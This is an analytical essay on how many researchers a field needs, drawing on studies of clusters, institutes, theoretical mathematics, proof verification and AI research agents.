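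Lin and colleagues compared teams that chose whether to work remotely. Someone who already has an idea may look for a distant specialist to run one analysis, and that team would then be remote because the work was routine. They also measured breakthroughs with the disruption index, so the dispute over long reference lists affects this result too.

The remote-team result, if correct, is compatible with the result on elite universities. An economist in a small department in the 1990s could have published as many good papers as she would have at Harvard and still done her most original thinking with the people she met every day.

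### Who gains from being nearby?

Most of the apparent conflict between these findings disappears if proximity matters mainly at the start of a career and of a working relationship. Waldinger's professors and the stars' co-authors were established researchers who already had the contacts they needed, while the doctoral students were still forming theirs. At Jussieu, the clearest effect came from putting strangers next to each other. This explanation is a reasonable guess, since the studies cover different subjects and countries and no single experiment has tested it.

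This explanation fits the dates better than the idea that distance has steadily mattered less. German professors seem to have managed without distinguished neighbours in the 1930s, when they had only letters, journals and trains to keep in touch with colleagues elsewhere. The Jussieu scientists had email, yet they still found new partners in their own building. Email makes it easy to write to people you already know, but it doesn't help you work out who else to write to. The economists fit less well, because established scholars did benefit from elite colleagues in the 1970s. They may have relied on neighbours for comments on early drafts, which German scientists with their own institutes and assistants needed less.

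For a small field, this suggests that experienced researchers can probably stay scattered if they already know one another, but that students should train where there is a strong group. Thirty people at thirty universities might publish excellent work for years while giving their students a poor start. That field would look successful in most of these studies, because they measure papers and patents but not whether new researchers replace the current ones.

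### A gradient, not a threshold

None of these studies found a minimum size for a cluster. At Jussieu, the effect operated between pairs of laboratories, so it could begin with two. Four laboratories in a building make 6 pairs, and twenty make 190. If each pair's chance of collaborating in a given year rose by 1.5 percentage points, four laboratories would produce one extra collaborating pair about every eleven years, and twenty would produce nearly three a year. This increase has no threshold, and it would slow once people ran out of time for new partners.

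There may be a similar pattern in Moretti's data. He reported that small and large clusters benefited about equally from being larger, but Wiebe traced this result to another coding error. After he corrected it, the elasticity was much higher in large clusters than in small ones. If the relationship is causal, a few extra inventors would add little to a small cluster and more to a large one. These would be increasing returns, but small clusters still produce patents.

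Shared equipment is the most likely source of a true threshold. If a microscope pays for itself only when five laboratories use it, a town with four won't buy one. Moretti's data would be poorly suited to detecting such a threshold even if every error were corrected, because an inventor has no entry for a year without patents. A cluster too small to produce any patents therefore wouldn't appear in the data.

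## Can founding an institute create a research cluster?

A founder trying to create a research cluster could start by buying shared equipment, such as a microscope, or by hiring the people who would use it. She could also offer conditions that universities rarely do, such as fifteen years of secure funding or freedom from teaching. Founders usually do several of these things at once, in places that already looked promising, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. The clearest evidence on how people and buildings compare in importance comes from departments that lost one or the other.

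### Losing people and losing buildings

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how the Nazi dismissals and the bombing of the Second World War affected science departments. Losing 10 per cent of its human capital reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output remained lower in the long run. The same percentage loss of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

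This is compatible with Waldinger's earlier finding that professors who stayed behind published no less after their colleagues were dismissed. The earlier study followed individuals, while this one measures whole departments, including the people who left and whoever replaced them. A department can therefore lose half its output even if no remaining member publishes less. Losing stars did much more damage than losing other scientists, which Waldinger attributes to stars helping to attract other successful scientists.

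A founder can't use the comparison to decide how to divide a budget, because a tenth of the staff and a tenth of the buildings don't cost the same. The bombed departments also kept most of their buildings, whereas a founder may have none. Still, most of the exiled scientists never came back, although the state could rebuild a laboratory within a few years.

### Hiring a star

If star scientists attract other good scientists, hiring one might start a cluster. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) tested this in *How stars matter*, using data on evolutionary biology at 140 American and Canadian universities from 1980 to 2008. They counted everyone at a university who published on the subject as one department, about 26 people on average. They defined a star as anyone in the top tenth by citation-weighted publications. Over the study period, 106 departments hired their first star. Because they did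 so in different years, the researchers could compare them with departments that had not yet hired one or never did.

After the star arrived, output per scientist rose by 46 per cent, excluding the star's own work. The output of scientists who were already there didn't change significantly. The gain came mainly from later recruits, whose publication records were 64 per cent better than those of earlier recruits.

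The 9 per cent of existing members who had already cited the star's work nearly doubled their output. The rest seem to have published a little less, though that estimate isn't statistically significant. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that departments may have moved posts and money towards the star's area.

The estimates imply a rise of about 76 per cent in departments outside the top 25 and no gain in the top 25, where existing members' output fell. This is encouraging for a founder, since a new institute has more in common with a lower-ranked department than with a top-25 one.

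Stars may prefer departments that are already improving, or a large gift may pay for both the star and the better recruits. But departments' output was flat in the years before the star came, and developmental biology at the same universities didn't improve significantly afterwards, though it probably would have if the whole university had become richer. These findings don't rule out a gift for evolutionary biology alone, and Agrawal and colleagues are cautious about calling the effect causal.

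Half of the recruits had been publishing for almost ten years or more when they joined, so most had probably come from other universities. The departments they joined therefore gained largely at the expense of others. A star in a young field could attract people from other subjects, which would make the field grow even if science as a whole didn't. But a star can attract recruits only if there are jobs for them, so a founder who spends the whole budget on one famous person loses most of the benefit.

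### Building a facility

The Diamond Light Source is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces X-rays bright enough to reveal the structure of proteins and materials. The British government first planned to build it at Daresbury in Cheshire, but chose Harwell, near Oxford, in 2000 after lobbying. Helmers and Overman (2017), in *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research*, used Daresbury to estimate what would have happened around Harwell without the synchrotron.

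According to Helmers and Overman's summary, *Where top science gets done*, proximity to Diamond increased the number of articles produced by scientists within 25 kilometres by about 11 per cent between 2000 and 2010. Most of the increase came from additional scientists, who were mainly new scientists rather than existing ones who had moved. Individual scientists don't seem to have become more productive.

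Research that didn't use the synchrotron also increased, which Helmers and Overman attribute to knowledge spillovers. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that universities and institutes near Diamond hired more people, some of whom also worked on other things.

Daresbury, the comparison site, had an older synchrotron that closed in 2008 (Materlik, Rayment and Stuart, *Diamond Light Source*). Scientists nearby lost their local machine during the study, so some of the 11 per cent could be a decline there. The study also covers only four years of Diamond's operation, which began in January 2007.

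Harwell was already a scientific hub with a leading university nearby, so the study is evidence that a facility can enlarge a cluster, which is easier than creating one. Daresbury's history is less encouraging, because it had a synchrotron from 1980 and the next one was still built in Oxfordshire.

### Three institutes

The Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge, the Janelia research campus in Virginia and the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico began with very different resources.

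| | LMB | Janelia | Santa Fe Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1947, as a unit in a physics laboratory | 2006 | 1984 |
| What came first | Secure salaries for people with a hard problem | A building and a large yearly budget | Meetings between scientists employed elsewhere |
| Size at the start | Two senior scientists, Max Perutz and John Kendrew | Planned for 24 group leaders | A small circle, many from Los Alamos |
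| Later size | Several hundred people | Several hundred people | A small resident faculty and many outside members |

Britain's Medical Research Council funded the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, which didn't get its own building until 1962, after the discoveries that made it famous. Max Perutz had begun work on the structure of haemoglobin in 1937 and needed more than twenty years to solve it. Francis Crick and James Watson joined his unit and worked out the structure of DNA there in 1953. All three won Nobel prizes in 1962, as did their colleague John Kendrew. Later work at the laboratory, such as Frederick Sanger's method of reading DNA, also won prizes.

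The Howard Hughes Medical Institute spent $500 million on the Janelia building and had it designed before choosing what the scientists would study, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment* (2007). Janelia's planners copied the LMB and AT&T's Bell Labs. They wanted small groups, leaders who still did experiments, shared equipment and internal funding instead of outside grants. Group leaders got renewable five-year appointments without tenure and about $1 million a year each for research.

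Janelia limited each group to six members so that the whole institute would work as one cluster. Its first director, Gerald Rubin, believed that people can't have meaningful contact with more than about twenty others, so members of a group of twenty would never need to talk to anyone outside it.

Janelia has since produced widely used sensors that make active nerve cells light up and much of the data behind wiring diagrams of the fruit fly's brain. One of its group leaders, Eric Betzig, shared a 2014 Nobel Prize for a new kind of microscope, but he and Harald Hess had built the first version in Hess's living room before Janelia opened.

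Janelia's results also have to be compared with what the same money would have achieved elsewhere, which nobody can observe. The Howard Hughes institute was already spending $470 million a year on just over 300 scientists at universities, or about $1.5 million each. Janelia's planned budget of $80 million a year, not including the cost of the building, would have paid for about 50 more.

The Santa Fe Institute studies what different complex systems, such as economies and ecosystems, have in common. It has no large laboratories and depends heavily on visitors and outside professors whose universities pay their salaries. Its best-known result is probably a 1997 theory of why larger animals use less energy per gram. The institute helped bring together the physicist and two biologists who developed the theory, which biologists still dispute. The institute kept its costs low by acting as a permanent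 meeting place, but this approach works only if its members have jobs elsewhere.

### What successful institutes have in common

Hollingsworth (2002), in *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science*, used case studies of about 200 organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. He identified major biomedical discoveries mostly by prizes, but also counted near misses, such as work that received many Nobel nominations without winning. Organisations with several major discoveries tended to control their own appointments and to change direction quickly. They had a moderate range of specialties, and their scientists met often, including over meals. Their leaders could see where science was heading and could criticise people without discouraging them.

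The most successful organisation was the relatively small Rockefeller University in New York. According to *Institutionalizing Excellence in Biomedical Research* (2012), which is also about Rockefeller, organisations that add specialties tend to become larger, more bureaucratic and less integrated, which harms discovery. This is an argument for a maximum size and offers little evidence about a minimum.

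The Santa Fe Institute's *The end of science* reports that Hollingsworth later recommended founding more than two dozen small, independent institutes next to American universities. His models were Rockefeller, the Salk Institute in California and Santa Fe, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Hollingsworth and co-authors recommend major investment*, which is not a neutral source. Rubin told Harvard Magazine that his "nightmare failure scenario" was for people to say that Janelia had become another Salk. He admired Salk, but his employer already funded scientists there.

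Hollingsworth's work is less prone to survivorship bias than most histories, because he and his colleagues also studied highly regarded organisations that had made few major discoveries. A feature shared by both groups, such as a good cafeteria, can't explain the difference between them. But an institute had to last long enough to earn a reputation before it could enter either group, so a small, independent institute that closed after eight years would be missing from both. Independent institutes may also be more likely to close early, because they have no parent university to pay the bills in a bad year. Good leadership is also easier to recognise after an institute has won prizes.

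### Institutes that ended

The Basel Institute for Immunology had much of what Hollingsworth recommends. The drug company Roche funded it, and about 50 scientists worked there with little hierarchy and were largely free to choose their research. Three scientists who worked there in the 1970s, Niels Jerne, Georges Köhler and Susumu Tonegawa, won Nobel prizes in the 1980s. In 2000 Roche decided to close the institute and turn it into a centre for medical genomics.

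Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which did early research on AI risk, opened in 2005 and grew to a few dozen people. The philosophy faculty, which housed it, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024.

The Basel institute depended on one company and the Oxford institute on one faculty, and doubling the staff of either would not have removed that risk. Neither seems to have closed because it was too small to do good work. For a founder who wants a cluster to last, a second source of money may help more than another ten researchers.

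### Institutes designed to close

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a temporary non-profit start-up that spends about five to seven years building one tool or data set that is too big for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. It has a full-time team, typically of ten to thirty people, and a budget in the tens of millions of dollars. The non-profit Convergent Research, which Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded in 2021, has launched several. E11 Bio is developing cheaper ways to map the wiring of brains, and Cultivarium makes tools for growing and engineering neglected microbes. The Lean FRO, which started in 2023, develops Lean, a programming language in which computers can check mathematical proofs.

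A temporary organisation suits a small field whose shared tool depends on a volunteer, because it pays people to do the work. But the problem of maintaining the tool returns when the organisation closes. Since the staff also leave then, any lasting cluster has to form among the tool's users, who may live anywhere.

The oldest of these organisations are only about five years old, and there doesn't yet seem to be an independent evaluation of whether they achieve more than ordinary grants of the same size. An evaluation modelled on Furman and Stern's study of cell collections would be a better test than counting papers. It would check whether research that could use a tool the organisation released grew faster after the release than similar research that couldn't.

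### Shared offices for AI safety

A founder can also provide only office space. In Berkeley, Constellation provides offices for AI safety researchers from many organisations. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) has done the same in London since 2023, and has housed both research organisations and training programmes. Each holds roughly between several dozen and a few hundred people, and the number changes through the year as people on short programmes come and go. Both say they help researchers meet, find mentors and start projects together.

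Those claims are plausible, given the evidence on proximity, but nobody appears to have measured the offices' effect. Lists of papers by people who work there don't measure it, because the offices select promising researchers and established organisations. Berkeley also had the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a large university before Constellation opened, so the office didn't create the cluster from nothing.

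The effect could be real but hard to detect. If sharing an office increased collaboration as much as becoming neighbours did at Jussieu, ten organisations in one office would form only about two extra collaborating pairs every three years. Advice and job offers might matter more than joint papers, but they leave fewer records.

Lightcone Infrastructure opened another Berkeley office in August 2021, a shared space for people working on AI risk and related causes. Its organisers closed it in March 2023 because they had come to doubt whether enlarging that community was doing good, not because of the office's size. They turned instead to running an event venue.

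An office with more suitable applicants than desks could settle much of this at little expense if it allocated some desks by lottery, as the Harvard experiment did with rooms, and compared the winners with the losers two or three years later. The comparison should include whether each person still works in the field, since an office might do more to keep newcomers than to make established researchers more productive.

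## Do theoretical fields need fewer people than experimental ones?

A theoretical institute needs little beyond salaries, offices and blackboards, and many theorists manage without an institute. Theorists have no expensive equipment to share, and the need to share such equipment is the most likely cause of a true threshold. They mostly work in small teams, and one person can sometimes finish a major result. Andrew Wiles, for example, worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, almost entirely alone. Kenna and Berche also estimate a much lower upper critical mass for pure mathematics than for physics, though the mathematics figure is doubtful.

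Wiles's proof also supports the opposite view, that theorists need other people who understand their work. Soon after he announced it in 1993, a referee found a gap, and Wiles needed about a year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to repair it. Other number theorists had to know the subject well enough to notice the gap and check the repair. More generally, people can correct, use or teach a theory only if they understand it.

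### How many people does it take to get a result?

Early quantum computing is a useful case because it was almost entirely theoretical. A quantum computer would use the laws of quantum physics to do some calculations much faster than an ordinary computer. The physicist David Deutsch described one in the abstract in 1985. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that such a machine could quickly factor large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. *From Quantum Mechanics to Quantum Software Engineering* (2024) and Shor's *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022) describe the steps in between.

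| Year | Step | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | An abstract model of a quantum computer | Deutsch |
| 1992 | A problem of little practical interest that a quantum computer solves faster | Deutsch and Richard Jozsa |
| 1993 | Another artificial problem, and a quantum version of a standard tool for finding repeating patterns | Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani |
| 1994 | A much faster way to find a repeating pattern in an idealised problem | Daniel Simon |
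| 1994 | Fast methods for two problems that matter in code-breaking | Shor |

Only six people took these five steps, though others worked on the subject without getting as far. Seven of the nine years passed between the first and second steps.

More people might have shortened the wait. Suppose each researcher has the necessary idea once in fifty years on average. Five researchers would then wait ten years on average and fifty would wait one, but having the idea would not require a minimum number of researchers.

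The wait also depended on who came across the problem. Shor had taken a lot of physics at college before he became a mathematician, and he thinks he understood Vazirani's 1992 talk at Bell Labs better than most computer scientists would have. He then looked for a useful problem that a quantum computer could solve, but got nowhere until he saw Simon's paper. He saw it only because he was on the committee of a leading computer science conference, which rejected the paper although he argued for it. Simon's method found repeating patterns, and Shor knew that one of the code-breaking problems was also about repeating patterns. One more person who knew both physics and mathematics might have helped more than twenty more physicists would have.

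Shor told nobody what he was trying to do, because he thought it was a long shot. Once he had a solution, his colleague Jeff Lagarias checked it and found a small, easily fixed error. Shor gave a seminar on a Tuesday, and by the weekend Vazirani had heard about it and called him. Quantum computing was a tiny field, but it could use the seminars, conferences and expert readers of computer science.

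Interest then grew rapidly. Many physicists thought that errors would make a large quantum computer impossible, but according to *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021), within two and a half years of Shor's algorithm theorists had proved that a machine with a low enough error rate could compute reliably. Shor again took the first steps, but Andrew Steane found one of the same error-correcting codes at about the same time, and two groups separately found another. The larger field made faster progress, though some of its members duplicated one another's work.

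The Polymath projects tested what happens when many people work on a single proof. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help prove a theorem about a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. Participants posted small, tentative ideas, and according to *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) the rules discouraged them from working for long on their own. They had a proof within weeks. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021) reports 15 later projects, six of which led to a peer-reviewed paper.

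*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) reports that several Polymath projects began well but stalled when their ideas met serious obstacles and participants' attention fell "below critical mass". People may have left because the ideas had run out, although this wording suggests that the projects failed for lack of people.

In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Participants in the Polymath project on prime gaps improved his argument and cut the figure to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then reached 600 by a different method, which the project used to get to 246. Both new ideas came from individuals, and the group was very good at improving on them. One person can therefore be enough to produce a theoretical result, as long as that person can find out what others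 already know.

### Who can check the proof?

The dispute over the abc conjecture shows what can happen when a proof has few qualified readers. The conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. If you multiply the different primes that divide a, b or c, the product is usually larger than c. An exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30. Roughly, the conjecture is that the product is hardly ever much smaller than c.

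In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. *Accepted proofs* (2023) describes them as about 500 pages long and written in a new mathematical language that replaced much of the framework other number theorists used. Experts held workshops in 2015 and 2016, but according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020), Mochizuki refused to attend and none led to an understanding of the theory.

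Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German mathematicians, went to Kyoto in 2018 to discuss one step, Corollary 3.12, which they could not follow. They concluded that small changes would not save the proof. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory into a different one. In 2020 a journal published by his institute accepted the papers. Mochizuki was its editor-in-chief, although the other editors said he took no part in the decision. Scholze told reporters that his view was "unchanged", according to The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs*.

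The dispute is still open. Joshi (2025) claims in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that his own papers supply what Mochizuki's lacked and answer every objection. Project LANA, an international group that wants to check the theory by computer, has suspended judgment on whether the proof has a gap or the group has failed to understand it. *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (ZEN University, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, many members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it.

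Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concludes that LANA has found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix did. Woit, a Columbia mathematician who has followed the dispute for years, calls this a non-expert opinion. A commenter on his post quoted passages in which LANA thinks Scholze and Stix's objection doesn't defeat Mochizuki's strategy, but says it has no proof of a condition the strategy depends on.

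A shortage of qualified readers is part of the problem. Mochizuki maintains that very few mathematicians understand the theory well enough to judge it, and *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) puts his team at ten. If he is right, almost nobody independent is qualified to referee the papers. His critics reasonably reject that premise, since two outsiders identified the doubtful step and LANA got stuck at the same place years later. If the argument has a gap, a hundred more readers would not have filled it unless one of them had a new idea.

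Other cases suggest that the size of the wider subject matters less than the number of mathematicians who already know the methods. Grigori Perelman, also working largely alone, posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003. His papers were very terse, but he built on methods that other geometers knew, and by 2006 several teams had written out the details. When Vinay Deolalikar claimed in 2010 to have settled P versus NP, the main open question in theoretical computer science, an online group in the style of Polymath soon agreed that his errors were probably beyond repair. A few independent experts may be enough to get a proof accepted or rejected, but there may not be that many for a theory written in a new mathematical language.

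### Can a computer replace the referees?

Referees can also struggle with a long proof, even when it is written in familiar language. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was "99% sure" the proof was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then began a project to check every step by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

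Mathematicians can now check proofs much faster in the programming language Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, and at about 17 million lines of Lean it was too long for anyone to read in full. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof within about a day. They used several independently written checkers, since a bug in one would probably not appear in the others. Xataka reports that one of these took 28 minutes.

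People still have to decide whether the computer has checked the right statement. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a one-line definition that Alpöge hadn't written. It was harder for OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof passed the checks, but mathematicians were still arguing about whether it answered the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. A young theoretical field may have this problem more often, because its members may not yet agree on the definitions.

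Lean also can't check a step until someone has stated it precisely, so LANA must first turn the disputed part of Mochizuki's argument into precise statements, which requires people who understand it. Mochizuki is drafting his own Lean code, which *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) treats as a tool for communication as well as verification. This could help even if the proof is wrong, because both sides would be arguing about the same statement.

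A proof may be certified even though nobody understands it. *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, an article in Superinteressante, reports that experts can't yet explain how the Riemann proof works. It also describes a weaker result that OpenAI published in October with a 49-page argument. Within weeks, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had reduced the argument to half a page. A computer could certify the long version, but an expert had to find the short one, which other people can learn from.

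Formal checking should help small and isolated fields most. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", in which mathematicians rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust because they can't check everything themselves. An unknown researcher with a proof checked in Lean doesn't need a famous colleague to vouch for its correctness. A field may soon need hardly any people to check proofs, but it will still need people to judge whether the results matter.

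### How foliation theory emptied

The mathematician William Thurston saw a field shrink because of his own success. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) argues that mathematical knowledge is held mainly in the minds of the people who work on a subject, and that papers only support it. Within a subfield, one person can often explain a new proof to another in a few minutes, while a talk on it takes an hour and the paper takes hours or days to read. Outsiders may not be able to follow the paper at all, so a theory can be lost in practice even if every library has a copy.

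In the 1970s Thurston proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay away from the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped entering it. Thurston thought that plenty of good problems remained. He blamed the decline on his papers, which assumed background knowledge that nobody had written down, and on having left other people few theorems to get credit for. About two decades later, he believed that few mathematicians understood the theory as it had been at its height.

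He took more care with his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. He sent notes on his way of thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and seminars around the world worked through them, sometimes spending three weeks on the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, but other specialists needed an hour's lecture first. He was also slow to publish proofs of everything he knew, which left theorems for others to prove, and the subject flourished.

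This is one man's account of two fields, and three-dimensional spaces may have offered better problems than foliations. Thurston also had a reason to defend his approach. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was replying to an article in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticised him for never fully publishing a major proof. They answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had avoided the question of whether the written record is reliable. But his story about foliations is more credible because he blames himself for much of what happened. It is also consistent with the finding by Azoulay and colleagues that outsiders avoid a subfield while its star is alive.

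### Do theorists gain from having more colleagues?

Theorists in the same subject compete, because only one person can be the first to prove a theorem. The collapse of the Soviet Union let researchers measure this competition. Soviet and Western mathematicians had rarely worked together before the collapse, according to Harvard's *After the Cold War*. NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) reports that over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians then emigrated and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States.

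Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* examines how the arrival of Soviet mathematicians affected those already in the United States. The Americans whose research overlapped most with that of the Soviets published less and wrote fewer "home run" papers, although they should have gained if theorists benefit from having more experts in their subject. They also became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or to stop publishing. The immigrants' own papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

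The most likely reason is that American universities had a limited number of posts and journals had a limited number of pages. The Americans may still have learned from the newcomers, and the result might not apply to a new field whose funder pays for extra posts. But the study suggests that adding able theorists can displace others if the number of jobs stays the same.

The same two economists later studied mathematicians who had stayed in the former Soviet Union. The clearest harm came from losing very productive co-authors, rather than colleagues who only worked nearby or on similar subjects. Azoulay and colleagues found something similar when eminent life scientists died.

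Departments also seem to make little difference to established mathematicians. *Productivity and mobility in academic research* (Dubois, Rochet and Schlenker, 2014) used a database of mathematics publications worldwide between 1984 and 2006, and found that the best departments succeeded much more by hiring promising people than by making them more productive. An earlier version, *What Does It Take to Become a Good Mathematician?*, adds that moving between institutions almost always helped a mathematician's career, while specialising early did not. Theorists can therefore probably work far apart, although Waldinger's results on the students of dismissed professors suggest that those in training need strong departments.

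### How many theorists keep a field alive?

Ten theorists with thirty-year careers need only one successor every three years, and a single active supervisor could train that many. But those students must also find posts and want to stay in the subject. Thurston observes that most mathematicians struggle to stay excited about a subject unless some colleagues share their excitement, even when their own work is going well.

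Theorists may also be less likely than experimenters to train anyone. The leader of a biology laboratory needs students and postdocs to do the experiments, and she trains possible successors by working with them. A theorist can prove theorems for a whole career without taking on students.

A theoretical field can probably survive with fewer people in total than an experimental one, because ten theorists might need only a few students, whereas ten biologists would need dozens of laboratory staff. But there is no good evidence that it can manage with fewer independent researchers to set problems, check one another's work and train successors.

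## Do AI research agents count towards the size of a field?

An AI research agent is a language model that can read papers, write and run programs, and decide what to try next, for hours or days at a time. A field that can't afford dozens of laboratory staff may now be able to pay for agents to do some of their work. Ten researchers who each direct several agents might produce as much as a far larger field. But researchers also propose ideas, check one another's results, train newcomers and decide which problems matter, so an agent that only runs experiments does only part of a colleague's job.

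### Problems with a score

Agents do best when a computer can score their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents to correct ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, so the results come partly from a company testing its own product.

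For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and shared the result with the other four. The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed. If a model resists false beliefs 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

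Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The comparison strongly favoured the agents. They tried about 150 methods per fault and saw how each one scored, while the researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. The best of 150 scores is also partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top-scoring method would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

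They also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. So agents can apparently propose useful ideas for this kind of problem. But the agents depended on earlier human research, and 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, which built on a 2023 paper.

Five agents that share a model and prefer the same technique count more like one research group than five. Extra copies of one agent wouldn't provide the independence between teams that Danchev and colleagues linked to higher replication rates.

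The agents did benefit from sharing a forum. When Chen and colleagues removed it from the sycophancy task, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. This looks like an agglomeration effect among agents, although it rests on a single run of each version.

### Questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions that have no score to improve, each the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

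They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments on rented computers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The agents' early hypotheses also resembled the authors' first ideas, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after testing them on small or artificial data sets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious faults, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

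Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team repeated one question with a rival model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

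The results probably differ from those of the Chen study because the agents in the Kirgis study had to work out for themselves what would count as a good answer, which they did badly. Chen and colleagues had chosen the ten faults and the benchmarks before the agents started, so an agent could tell at once whether a method had failed.

### Seven hundred mathematics papers at once

A model can now produce good mathematical results faster than mathematicians can read them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports, from OpenAI's own figures, that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours each of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Outsiders can't reproduce this without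 the model.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results had a computer-checked proof in Lean. People have to check the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in one argument on which the other two relied. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

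Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the remaining manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a person who had proved the collection's result on the Riemann hypothesis would instantly win a Fields Medal. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found that seven were relevant and only one was formally verified.

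### Has human review become the limit?

The shortage of qualified checkers is likely to be worst in small fields. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results lack a Lean proof. If two experts each need 20 hours per result, checking them all would take 8,640 hours, or five or six people working for a year. Mathematics as a whole could easily spare that much time, but an expert on fluids can't check a paper on number theory, and a specialty with ten qualified readers might receive a year's worth of refereeing at once.

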